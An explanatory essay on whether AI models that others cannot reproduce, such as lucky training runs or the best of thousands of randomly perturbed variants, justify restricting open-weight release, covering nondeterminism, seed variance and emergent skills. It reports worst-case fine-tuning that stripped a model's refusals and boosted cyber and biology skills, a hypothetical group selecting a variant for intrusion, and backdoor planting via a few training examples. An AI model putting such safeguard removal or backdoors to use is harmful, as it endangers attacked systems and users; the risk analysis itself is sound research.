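# Unreproducible AI models, misuse, and whether to restrict public release

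## The concern, its premises and the basic terms

The debate over whether developers should publish powerful AI models is partly about misuse. One worry is that a malicious actor (a person, group or state that would use a model to cause serious harm) could end up with a model better than anyone else's, through a process that others cannot repeat. If that could happen, the reasoning goes, developers should be slower to release models for anyone to download, or should stop doing so.

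In a hypothetical case, a small group downloads a capable model from a public website. The group has far too little money to build such a model itself, but it can afford to make thousands of copies, change each one slightly at random, and test every copy on the same exercises in breaking into computer systems. Most copies do about as well as the original or worse, but one does far better. The group keeps that copy, deletes the rest, and tells nobody which model it started from or what it changed.

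The intruders in the example are invented, but their search method exists. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 random variants of a public language model, scored each on a small set of problems and kept the best. In their main comparisons they kept fifty and took a majority vote among the answers, though for some tasks the single best variant already gave decent results. The tasks were mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry; none involved intrusion. Variants that gained most on one task tended to get worse at others, but this would hardly matter to the group in the example, which cares about only one task. Researchers disagree about where the gains come from. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then matched or beat them on most reasoning tasks without changing the model.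 They did this by adding a random bias to the model's output scores and selecting and voting among the answers.

### Weights, training, seeds and fine-tuning

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers and a program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers, called weights, set the strength of connections in a network of simple processing units, and together they determine what the model produces for a given input. The weights are set by training. A program feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a leading model, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the whole process costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Anyone who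 has the resulting file can run or alter the model without paying that cost again.

Chance enters at several points. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. Computers generate this sort of randomness from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of "random" numbers every time. In the search that Gan and Isola ran, a seed fixes each variant, which they write as

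θ′ = θ + σ · ε(s)

Here θ is the list of original weights, ε(s) is a list of random numbers generated from the seed s, one for each weight, and σ is a small number that sets the size of the change. If σ is 0.005, a weight of 0.120 whose random number is 0.8 becomes 0.124.

The secret in the opening case could therefore be just the name of the public model, a seed, and a value of σ. Someone with these details and the same software could rebuild the variant. Others would have to search afresh, and might find different weights that did the job just as well. So "nobody can repeat it" can mean that nobody can recreate the same weights, or that nobody can produce a model that does the same job.

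Fine-tuning, the more common way to alter a model, means training an existing model further, typically on a narrower body of material. It costs far less than making a model from scratch. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's own model gpt-oss before its release, as an attacker might. They assumed that the attacker was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not have built a model of that quality from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity they used "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

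The opening case works as well with fine-tuning as with random changes. The group would run the training many times, with different seeds and data, and keep the best result.

The group needed to be able to download the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Many developers do not publish these, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rerun the process that made it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people send requests to the model through a website or a programming interface. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's machines. The main practical difference is control after release. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model.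 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are public. A hosting site can take a file down, but it cannot delete the copies that people already have.

### The argument

Set out step by step, the argument has five premises.

Premise 1: Some models better than the available ones arise in ways that nobody else can repeat.

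Premise 2: A malicious actor may find such a model, or obtain it from whoever did.

Premise 3: Others cannot match it in time.

Premise 4: Sole possession of it helps attack more than defence.

Premise 5: Public weights supply the starting material for such a model, or are themselves the prize.

Conclusion: Developers should restrict the public release of model weights, or governments should require them to.

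"Obtain" in premise 2 covers theft as well as luck, since a malicious actor might steal a closed model that it could never have made. "In time" in premise 3 refers to a private lead, meaning the period in which one holder has a capability that some stated group of others lacks. A lead can be two weeks or three years, and these would justify very different measures. Premise 4 is a claim about the offence–defence balance, which is whether a capability, once available, is more useful to attackers or defenders. The question arises because many of the relevant skills serve both. Finding a flaw in software, for example, is the first step towards either exploiting or repairing it.

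The conclusion that release should be restricted could mean a ban on publishing any capable model, a ban above some threshold, a delay, or a test that a model has to pass first. Someone who accepts all five premises must still judge whether the reduction in danger justifies the drawbacks of restriction, because the premises don't settle that question.

The argument has no canonical author. It is pieced together from claims that people made separately, often for other purposes. Gan and Isola come closest to providing a technical basis for the opening case, but they were studying how training shapes a model, not misuse. OpenAI grants a version of premise 5 in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which says that malicious parties could enhance the harmful capabilities of a model they had downloaded.

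Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) stated the conclusion early and clearly in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They held that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but left room for later release once society is better prepared and safeguards have improved. They also argued that the offence–defence balance is likely to tilt towards offence as models grow more capable. However, their claim is about models that everybody can download, while Premise 4 is about a model that only one party has, so evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

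An older form of the fear is closer to the opening case. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to be open about its work. They did not know then how much computing power would matter, and they pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open-weight model could become their own leading laboratory. Alexander finds the present situation less frightening because he thinks people can use a downloaded model but not improve on it. The group in the opening case is an exception because it can improve on a model.

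Alexander found nobody who admitted to leading the side that wants a ban on open-weight models, while more than a hundred companies had signed a letter supporting open weights. The policy question is still under discussion. In *Where the Weight Lies* (November 2026), Meyers asked what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### Better than what?

"Better" in premise 1 needs a task and a comparison group. The task matters because a model can lead at intrusion and be mediocre at everything else. The comparison group matters more, and the two obvious choices are every public model, meaning every model that anyone can download, and every model that anyone holds, including the leading companies' closed models and any they have not yet announced.

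The gpt-oss experiment shows how much these can differ. After their hostile fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with other open-weight models on tests of dangerous biological knowledge and found it generally the most capable, though by small margins. They had not fine-tuned the rival models in the same way, which biased the comparison in favor of their own. Compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model of the same year, the altered model scored one point higher on one of their in-house biology tests and lower on all the rest.

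Suppose a hostile group had made that file in secret. Its model would be superior to any public model, so the argument's starting premise would be met. But it would not be superior to every model in existence, because at least one company already had a stronger one. That company could study what a model of that strength makes possible, and could have lent its own to the people who would have to defend against the group. The distinction matters because it affects whether anybody is in a position to see the attack coming.

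The gap exists for intrusion too. The Decoder reported that when the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they found it the strongest open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading American models. A secret variant of Kimi K3 could therefore beat every public model and remain weaker than what some defenders have. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview to Apple, Google, Microsoft and others, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This let them look for flaws in their own systems first, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* presents as a head start for defenders. The concern is most serious when a model is superior to anything anyone else holds, because no defender would then have such a head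 start.

At least one developer has written the distinction into its release rules. In December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its weights, issued a policy that assigns each new model one of three levels for each type of danger. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open models after standard checks. A model that equals or beats the best open models but is weaker than the best closed ones also needs an additional risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If a model matches or beats the best closed models in even one dangerous field, DeepSeek has to show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights. If it can't, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular capabilities.

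### Unpublished models and release decisions

Discussions of this subject often merge two questions: what to do about an unpublished model, and whether to publish an existing model.

The opening case raises the question about unpublished models, because the group never meant to release its variant. No rule about releasing that variant would affect the group, and the authorities may not know the variant exists. They can only act indirectly, by making intrusion harder, watching for its effects, or limiting the public models from which such groups start.

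In a release decision, by contrast, a known developer has a finished model and can test it before choosing. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and used the results of the hostile fine-tuning when it decided to publish. The developer can consider marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. It also has to consider that it cannot take the weights back after release.

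"Release" can mean offering access to a model through a company's service or publishing its weights. The argument is about publishing weights. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that decision concerned who could use the model through Anthropic's service. Under DeepSeek's policy, the company may withhold a model's weights and still sell access to it. According to the policy, as quoted in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* ("Has DeepSeek changed its mind about being open?"), the issue is seldom whether to release a model at all, and more often how and on what conditions.

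Premise 5 joins the two questions with an "or", and each leads to a different argument. If public weights are the starting material, the danger is a secret model made from them, and every premise about sole possession applies. If malicious actors want the published model itself, publication gives it to them and everyone else at the same time, so nobody has a private lead over anyone who can download and run it. Premises 3 and 4 then no longer apply, and the case for restriction has to rest on the claim, made by Seger and colleagues, that a capability everyone has helps attackers more than defenders.

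## What it means for a model to be unreproducible

Premise 1 concerns models that nobody else can reproduce. Reproducing a model can mean at least three things, two of which have little to do with the danger.

Exact reproduction means getting the same weights, bit for bit. Statistical reproduction means following the same recipe (the data, the training program and its settings) and getting models that score about the same on average, though no two have identical weights. Capability reproduction means getting a model that can do the same things by any route, perhaps with different data, a different design or a much larger budget.

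Published definitions often blur exact reproduction with looser kinds. The survey *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) defines one type of reproducibility as getting the "same or adequately similar outcome", which covers both exact and statistical reproduction. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires developers to describe their data well enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, objects that such a system won't have identical weights. This matters to anyone who wants to check how a company made its model, but hardly matters to anyone worried about a private lead, because a substantially equivalent system would end the lead.

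The holder of a model has something that others lack only if capability reproduction fails. Suppose that a group of intruders has a model that can break into 40 of 100 test systems. If a defender trains a different model that breaks into the same 40 at a similar cost, the intruders lose their lead, even if the defender could never recreate their weights. They would keep it if nobody else's model got past 10, even if they had perfect records and could rebuild their own model bit for bit. Exact reproduction is therefore a poor guide to whether the intruders have a lead. So is statistical reproduction, because a rival who does badly with the intruders' recipe may do well with another.

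It matters that the defender's model breaks into the *same* 40 systems, because two models with equal scores can succeed on different ones. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) describes training a small image classifier 100 times, varying only the sources of chance. Accuracy stayed close to 90%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, but any two of the models disagreed on about 10.7% of the test images on average. If intrusion models differ in a similar way, a defender could match the attacker's score and still miss flaws that the attacker's model finds. Image classifiers are a weak guide to intrusion, but the example shows why equal average scores don't establish that two models have the same capability.

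Scores can also make a rival seem to have fallen short when only the testing differed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that results on mathematical reasoning tests depend heavily on subtle choices in how researchers run the tests.

If "nobody else can repeat" means that nobody else can match the capability, premise 1 overlaps with premise 3, that others cannot match the model in time. Premise 1 then adds only the claim that an unusual or accidental process can produce a better model.

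### Lost seeds and incomplete records

The simplest reason a run cannot be repeated is that nobody recorded the seed. Someone who knows everything else about the run can try seeds one after another. This is feasible in a search like Gan and Isola's, where each try takes little compute, but in a full training run each guess takes as much compute as the original.

Recording the seed may not be enough to reproduce a model. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn explain that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple graphics chip produce three different sequences from the same seed, because each platform has its own random number generator. The order of the training data can also change with the number of chips sharing the work. Hatta's list of what determines a trained model includes the data, the code, the software versions, the chips and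 their drivers, and the connections between machines.

When these things stay the same, the seed can be enough to reproduce a model. Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, retrained a language model with 163 million weights more than a month after the original run, on a different rented machine with the same type of chips. The run took less than three and a half hours. To his surprise, the new model file matched the original bit for bit.

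### Rounding, and how small differences grow

A less obvious cause is arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. Double precision, a common format, holds about 16 significant decimal digits, and in the region of 10^16 it can represent only even whole numbers. A computer that adds 1 to 10^16 therefore has to round the result, and gets 10^16 back. So the order of a calculation matters:

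(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic both would be 1. Training mostly uses formats with fewer digits, so that rounding takes effect at much smaller numbers.

The order varies because a graphics chip divides a long sum among many units working at once. In the fastest method, each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the units can finish in a different order each run. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the variation in attention, one of the main operations in a language model, to this method. Even if one machine always uses the same order, another type of chip may use a different one.

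A single discrepancy of this kind is tiny. But each training step uses the current weights to calculate the next adjustment, so slightly different weights lead to slightly different adjustments. Over thousands of steps, these differences can build up until the two runs have quite different weights.

Summers and Dinneen measured this directly by training the image classifier twice with every random choice fixed, but changing one starting weight in the second run by the smallest amount the number format allows. After one pass through the data, the two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, it differed by 10.42 points (41.27% against 30.85%). The second run did not reproduce the first model exactly, but their accuracy at the end of training was almost the same (90.12% and 90.0%).

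*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) also found that changing a single weight early in training made otherwise identical runs diverge, but that runs quickly became less sensitive to such changes as training went on. The distance between the runs' weights did not grow exponentially, contrary to what a simple theory of chaotic systems would suggest. Networks that had already had long pre-training were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights. This suggests that a fine-tuned model is usually easier to approximate than one trained from scratch, although stability varied greatly between tasks, and further pre-training on general text sometimes reduced it.

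### What deterministic training achieves

Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of the additions in every sum. This slows the computation, because units that finish early have to wait their turn. Qiang and colleagues report that in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, a fixed order reduces the speed of the backward pass (the part of a training step that works out the adjustments) by up to 37.9%. They rearranged the work so that fewer units stood idle, which made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times as fast as before.

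DeepSeek has applied the idea to a whole frontier model. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic calculation throughout training and use, with what the company itself judges to be "minimal performance overhead". In one part of the backward pass, for example, each processing unit keeps its own partial sums, and the program then adds these together in a fixed order. DeepSeek says it did this because a run that behaves the same way twice is easier to debug.

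Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from how well its own answers did, adds a difficulty. One program usually generates the answers and another does the training, and the two may round numbers differently. If a rounding difference changes one word of an answer, it also changes what the model learns from. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a fixed order of calculation that gives identical results in both programs, even when they spread the work over different numbers of chips.

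Getting the same result on different types of hardware is harder. PyTorch, a standard programming framework for this work, has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*). *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library that makes different devices perform each operation in the same order. Training a language model with about a billion weights took around 60% more computation with the library.

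Donaghy and colleagues used this library to train OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion weights. They published the data, the code and a copy of the model from every hundredth step. Anyone can rerun a single step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches to the last bit. Rerunning the entire training on one such machine is not feasible, so they propose that many people each check a few steps.

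An outsider may not need the original type of chip. The software in *Hawkeye* (2026) runs on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduces the results of matrix multiplication on several NVIDIA chips, if the user knows which chip to imitate. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, though not the only one.

Rounding is therefore mostly a problem of engineering and expense. Only someone who has the training data and the recipe can use these methods to recreate a model.

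### Secret data and cost

Many developers withhold both the training data and the recipe. Some do so to protect their business, but Hatta points out that the law can also prevent them from releasing the data, which often contain personal information or copyrighted text. Without the data and the recipe, outsiders cannot attempt an exact or a statistical reproduction.

Secrecy is a weaker obstacle to matching what a model can do. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compared four models in early 2025, chosen as the highest-scoring open-weight and closed models on a general leaderboard from Stanford University. They came from Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company had reached the top group with its own data and methods, and two of them had not published their weights. This is evidence about overall ability only, because a general leaderboard can't show whether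 one of the models had a narrow, dangerous skill that the others lacked.

Cost can prevent someone from reproducing a model even if they know everything about how it was made. Hatta considers it unrealistic to expect most organisations to fully reproduce a model with a trillion weights at 2026 prices. But the group in the opening case spent very little, so cost can't be what stops a large company or a government from reproducing its model. Cost could stop poorer groups from reproducing a model made by a state or a leading developer.

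### Four hard cases

Suppose the group in the opening case writes down the seed of its best variant. That record helps only the group, and outsiders who guess the method still have to search for an equally good variant. If one variant in a thousand is that good, 3,000 independent tries would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That many tries is practical when each is a small random change, but extremely expensive when each means training a frontier model from scratch. The seed would let outsiders skip the search. Without it, the group's lead depends on how rare such variants are and how much each try costs.

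A merged model raises a different problem. Merging combines existing models, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. Kwok and colleagues explain that this requires models that lie in the same region of low error, which is generally true of models fine-tuned from the same base model. Suppose a hobbyist merges two models, gets a surprisingly capable result and loses the notes. The recipe may be recoverable from the model file. If a certain weight is 0.10 in one parent, 0.20 in the other and 0.13 in the merged model, the hobbyist used 70% of the first and 30% of the second, and the remaining weights can confirm this. This works only for simple averages, and only if both parents are still available. Otherwise, exact reproduction may be impossible even for the hobbyist, who still has the model.

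Only the developer of a closed model has its training records. A developer that trains deterministically could rebuild its model bit for bit by paying to train it again, while outsiders may have no model as good. The developer can therefore have a large lead even if luck played no part in training. That lead matters to the argument about misuse if the developer is malicious or if someone steals the weights.

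The last case is an open-weight model whose developer keeps the training data private. On a literal reading of premise 1, nobody else can reproduce the model, but the developer has no private lead because the weights are public.

The maker could keep an advantage by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few pieces of training data are enough to plant one. Users who cannot check the training cannot rule out a backdoor, and the maker might know how to trigger it in a model that everyone else is using.

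### Copying the file

A model's weights are a file, which a computer can copy perfectly without any information about how the model was made. An unreproducible model therefore does not run out, unlike a batch of a drug that a chemist made by accident and cannot work out how to make again. Checking a copy is also quick. A program can reduce a file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which in practice will differ if even one bit of the file does. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash a language model with eight billion weights, together with the additional numbers that the training program keeps, on a computer with an Apple M3 chip.

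Running a large model takes more equipment than storing it, but far less than making it. Solaiman and colleagues put the file of DeepSeek's V3 model at about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. They estimated that the graphics chips needed to run it cost at least $256,000, not counting the servers. Anyone with that equipment and the file can use the model without understanding its training. Without the file, even someone who knows the complete recipe has to pay for the training again and may get a different model.

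For this reason, having a copy of the model matters more than knowing how to make it in the cases that worry people. The group in the opening case keeps the capability as long as it has a copy, even if it can't repeat its discovery. Anyone else who obtains that copy, whether a rival group or the police, gets the whole capability at once.

The same model file can give different answers to the same prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that responses can change with the number and type of chips and with how many requests the computer processes together. Yang and colleagues cite a difference of up to nine percentage points in accuracy for one model with seven billion weights. Calculating in a more precise number format reduces the problem but increases memory traffic. A thief may therefore get somewhat different results from the original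 owner, but this obstacle is small compared with training the model again.

Know-how is still valuable for making the next model. A group that got its model by luck can fine-tune it or search around it for improvements, but has no reliable way to produce a successor when other developers catch up.

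## Whether chance can produce a better model

Two runs of the same training recipe can end with different weights, but premise 1 also requires that one run can turn out noticeably more capable than the others purely by luck. How likely this is depends on how widely the results of repeated runs vary. Even the luckiest run gains little if all the results are close to the average, but one lucky run could matter a great deal if a few runs learn a skill that the rest lack entirely.

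### How much repeated runs differ

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 10 runs will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 10 runs to 1,000 costs a hundred times as much and adds only 1.7 standard deviations, so chance produces a much better model only when the standard deviation is large.

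In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models from scratch, differing only in their random starting weights, and measured how much their scores varied. Each model had about seven billion weights and learned from 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the models' final scores on three tests, in per cent, and the best score a normal distribution would predict for larger numbers of runs.

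| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 70.1 | 0.12 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.1 | 0.52 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 11.9 | 1.75 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 17.6 |

A thousand runs would raise the HellaSwag score by less than half a point. The gain on HumanEval appears larger, but that test has only 164 problems and one standard deviation is about three problems, so some of the gain may come from chance in the test rather than a better model.

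The ten models averaged 25.9% on the standard form of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing would give about the same score. Madaan and colleagues also trained a larger model, with about 13 billion weights, on the same mix of data. Its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, so a larger model and longer training produced a gain that none of the ten seeds did.

Other repeated training runs of models with billions of weights also show little variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a three-billion-weight model, each with different starting weights and a different data order. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points over three runs of a seven-billion-weight model that handles images and text, although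 a software quirk meant that all three runs used the same data order.

Fine-tuning results can vary more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports fine-tuning with five seeds on a range of language tasks. On the most variable task, the variance was 18.2, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. No seed did consistently better than the others across tasks and models, including 42, which some practitioners believe to be lucky. Good results with a seed in one setting are therefore little evidence that it will work well in another.

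*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives stronger evidence because its test had 1,000 questions. The scores of fine-tuned models varied between seeds about twice as much as the choice of questions could explain. Equally good models that merely missed different questions should not have varied more than that, so some of these models must have been better than others.

Nothing comparable is known for frontier models, because training them repeatedly costs too much. *Pythia* (2023) explains that its developers trained one copy of each model in their research collection because using 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million, even though the largest model had only 12 billion weights. *Signal and Noise* (2025) also describes retraining with different seeds as too expensive at large scale. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that comparisons across several seeds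 are rare even for fine-tuning, because each run of a large model is so expensive.

A small sample can also miss a rare lucky run. If one run in 20 produced a much better model, a set of ten runs would include no such run about 60% of the time. When none of ten runs produces one, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The results from Madaan and colleagues therefore show that typical runs are alike, but they can't rule out an exceptional one.

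### Selection on noise

Picking the highest-scoring model from many tries favors lucky models as well as good ones. Suppose 100 models can each solve half of all problems of some kind, and each is tested on 100 problems. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points, so the best will probably be about 62 or 63. On 100 new problems, the model with that score will get about 50, because it is no better than the others.

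Chance has a large effect on scores from small tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models on mathematics tests 20 times each, changing only the seed that governs how a model picks its words. The standard deviation of a single model's score ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, and the variation was greatest on tests with 30 or 40 questions. A group that tested its variants once on a test of that size could easily mistake a lucky score for a real improvement.

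Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether models that scored higher by chance were really better. He trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After the longest training (64 passes through the data), the highest and lowest accuracies differed by 1.4 percentage points. The average was 94.42%, and some runs exceeded 95%.

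He then split the 10,000 test photographs into halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02%, so choosing a lucky seed gained almost nothing. The best run on the first half scored below the average on the second.

Jordan's explanation is that a fully trained network's errors on different photographs are nearly independent. In one pair of difficult photographs, 36.2% of the networks got the first right and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, about 22.0% of the networks (36.2% × 60.7%) should have got both right. The actual figure was 21.8%. A network with a high score had mostly been lucky, and its luck would not carry over to a different set of photographs. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores.

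He also found exceptions. After only four passes through the data, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other too. Real differences also appeared when he fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model known for unstable fine-tuning, but not when he fine-tuned the smaller BERT-base. They appeared again when the test data came from a different source than the training data. This last exception matters to an intruder, because the systems it attacks won't closely match the exercises it trained its model on.

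In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) give another exception. They trained ten small networks, differing only in seed, to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each of 100 images, they then used a program to try to prove that no alteration below a certain size could change the network's answer. On average the proof succeeded for 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

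On the digits, some networks really were better by chance. Those that did well on 50 of the images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of about 96%. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31%. The networks were tiny, and resisting altered images is very different from breaking into computers. But the experiment shows that models with the same scores on ordinary tests can differ greatly in a property that nobody selected for.

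A competent group can guard against choosing a model that scored well by luck by testing the winner again on new problems. This removes false discoveries and takes little work compared with the search. Noise is therefore a good reason to doubt an announced discovery, but it doesn't rule out a careful group making a real one.

### Skills that some runs acquire and others don't

Results don't follow a bell curve when a skill is all or nothing. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add, using hundreds of random seeds. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they had to learn a method that worked for longer numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs doing well and others largely failing despite using the same training recipe.

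The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Anyone who trained only one model at each size, as developers usually do, could have seen a sudden jump between two sizes and attributed it to scale, when the larger model was just a lucky run. Below a minimum size, no run succeeded. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide the layer was, though they made no errors on the lengths they had trained on.

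Training full-sized language models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated repeated runs. They took two public models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and replaced the weights near the output with random ones. They then trained each model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different random replacements for each mixture.

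When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, their scores formed two clusters, one close to zero and the other at 25% or above. Once the share exceeded 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The larger model's scores formed only one cluster at 10%, and every run performed at or above the level of guessing.

The lucky models had less of an advantage than the two clusters suggest. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, and the models that scored near zero had largely failed to answer in the required format, so much of the luck was in learning to give a valid letter. The scoring doesn't fully explain the split, which also appeared when the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the right answer. But with a slightly bigger model, or a little more of the right data, every run learned what only some had learned by luck.

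*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined when and why such skills appear during training. It used ten runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) had earlier assembled 50 such runs and found that training was generally very consistent between seeds, with some outliers.

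In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tasks, the model sees the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do this, and the rest learned it abruptly, at very different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and at 160 million and 410 million weights all ten runs succeeded.

The leap comes from changes in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each word draws on each earlier word. To continue the sequence, a model needs some attention units that look back one place and others that find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. Before the leap, these units spread their attention fairly evenly; afterwards, they had the right patterns. When the researchers copied the later patterns into a version of the model saved just before the leap, that version could do most of the task.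 In a separate experiment with an artificial task, they pushed the attention towards the correct pattern from the start, and a model that would normally have learned in sudden jumps learned smoothly and almost at once. Someone who understands what a lucky training run found may therefore be able to reproduce it without relying on chance.

The main tests used single examples, and the largest of these models is tiny by today's standards. Still, both experiments suggest that luck matters most when a model is barely large enough to learn a skill. At a somewhat larger size, nearly every training run produces a model with that skill.

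For skills like these, the chance of success matters more than the standard deviation. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 64% in 20 runs and 95% in 60. A rival starting from nothing needs an average of 1/p = 20 runs, though the lucky group may have needed only one. The group's advantage is then the cost and time of about 20 runs, provided that the rival knows the recipe and can recognise success.

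### Random changes to a finished model

The search in the opening case starts from a finished model, so each try is far cheaper than a training run. Gan and Isola define solution density to describe how often such tries succeed:

δ(m) = P[score(θ + σ·ε) ≥ score(θ) + m]

The density δ(m) is the probability that a random change to a model's weights raises its score on a task by at least m points. If 30 of 1,000 variants beat the original by five points or more, δ(5) is 0.03. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, density rose with size.

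Gan and Isola's search method, RandOpt, gives each random variant a value of σ from a short list, scores the variants, keeps the best (typically 50) and combines their answers to each new question by vote. The variants don't depend on one another, so many computers can work on them at once. Gan and Isola searched 2,000 variants of a seven-billion-weight model in 3.2 minutes on 200 NVIDIA GH200 chips. A single chip would take about 11 hours.

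Variants of larger models were more specialised. Gan and Isola ranked 500 variants on each of seven tasks, and the rankings differed more between tasks when the original model was larger. This could hamper an intruder whose work requires several skills at once, such as reading code and planning a long sequence of steps.

Part of the improvement was also superficial. On GSM8K, Gan and Isola separated problems the original model had got wrong from those it had answered correctly but in a form the marking program rejected. Better formatting contributed 19.0 percentage points, about three-fifths of the gain, and newly correct answers contributed 12.3. The gain from newly correct answers is still considerable, but Gan and Isola leave open how far random changes can take a model beyond its original abilities. On the tasks they tried, gains levelled off as they increased the number of variants.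 RandOpt achieved almost nothing when it started from an untrained network.

Dufour and colleagues questioned whether the search finds better models. When they changed the weights in only one block of a seven-billion-weight model, much of the gain remained. They also compared several methods on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. The original model scored 63.3%, and a vote among the best of 1,000 altered models raised this to 74.7%. But a vote among varied answers from the unaltered model scored 77.7% with no search. Their own method, which searches for random biases in the unaltered model's output scores, reached 81.3%. On this test, anyone with the public model could match the altered ones without searching for lucky weights.

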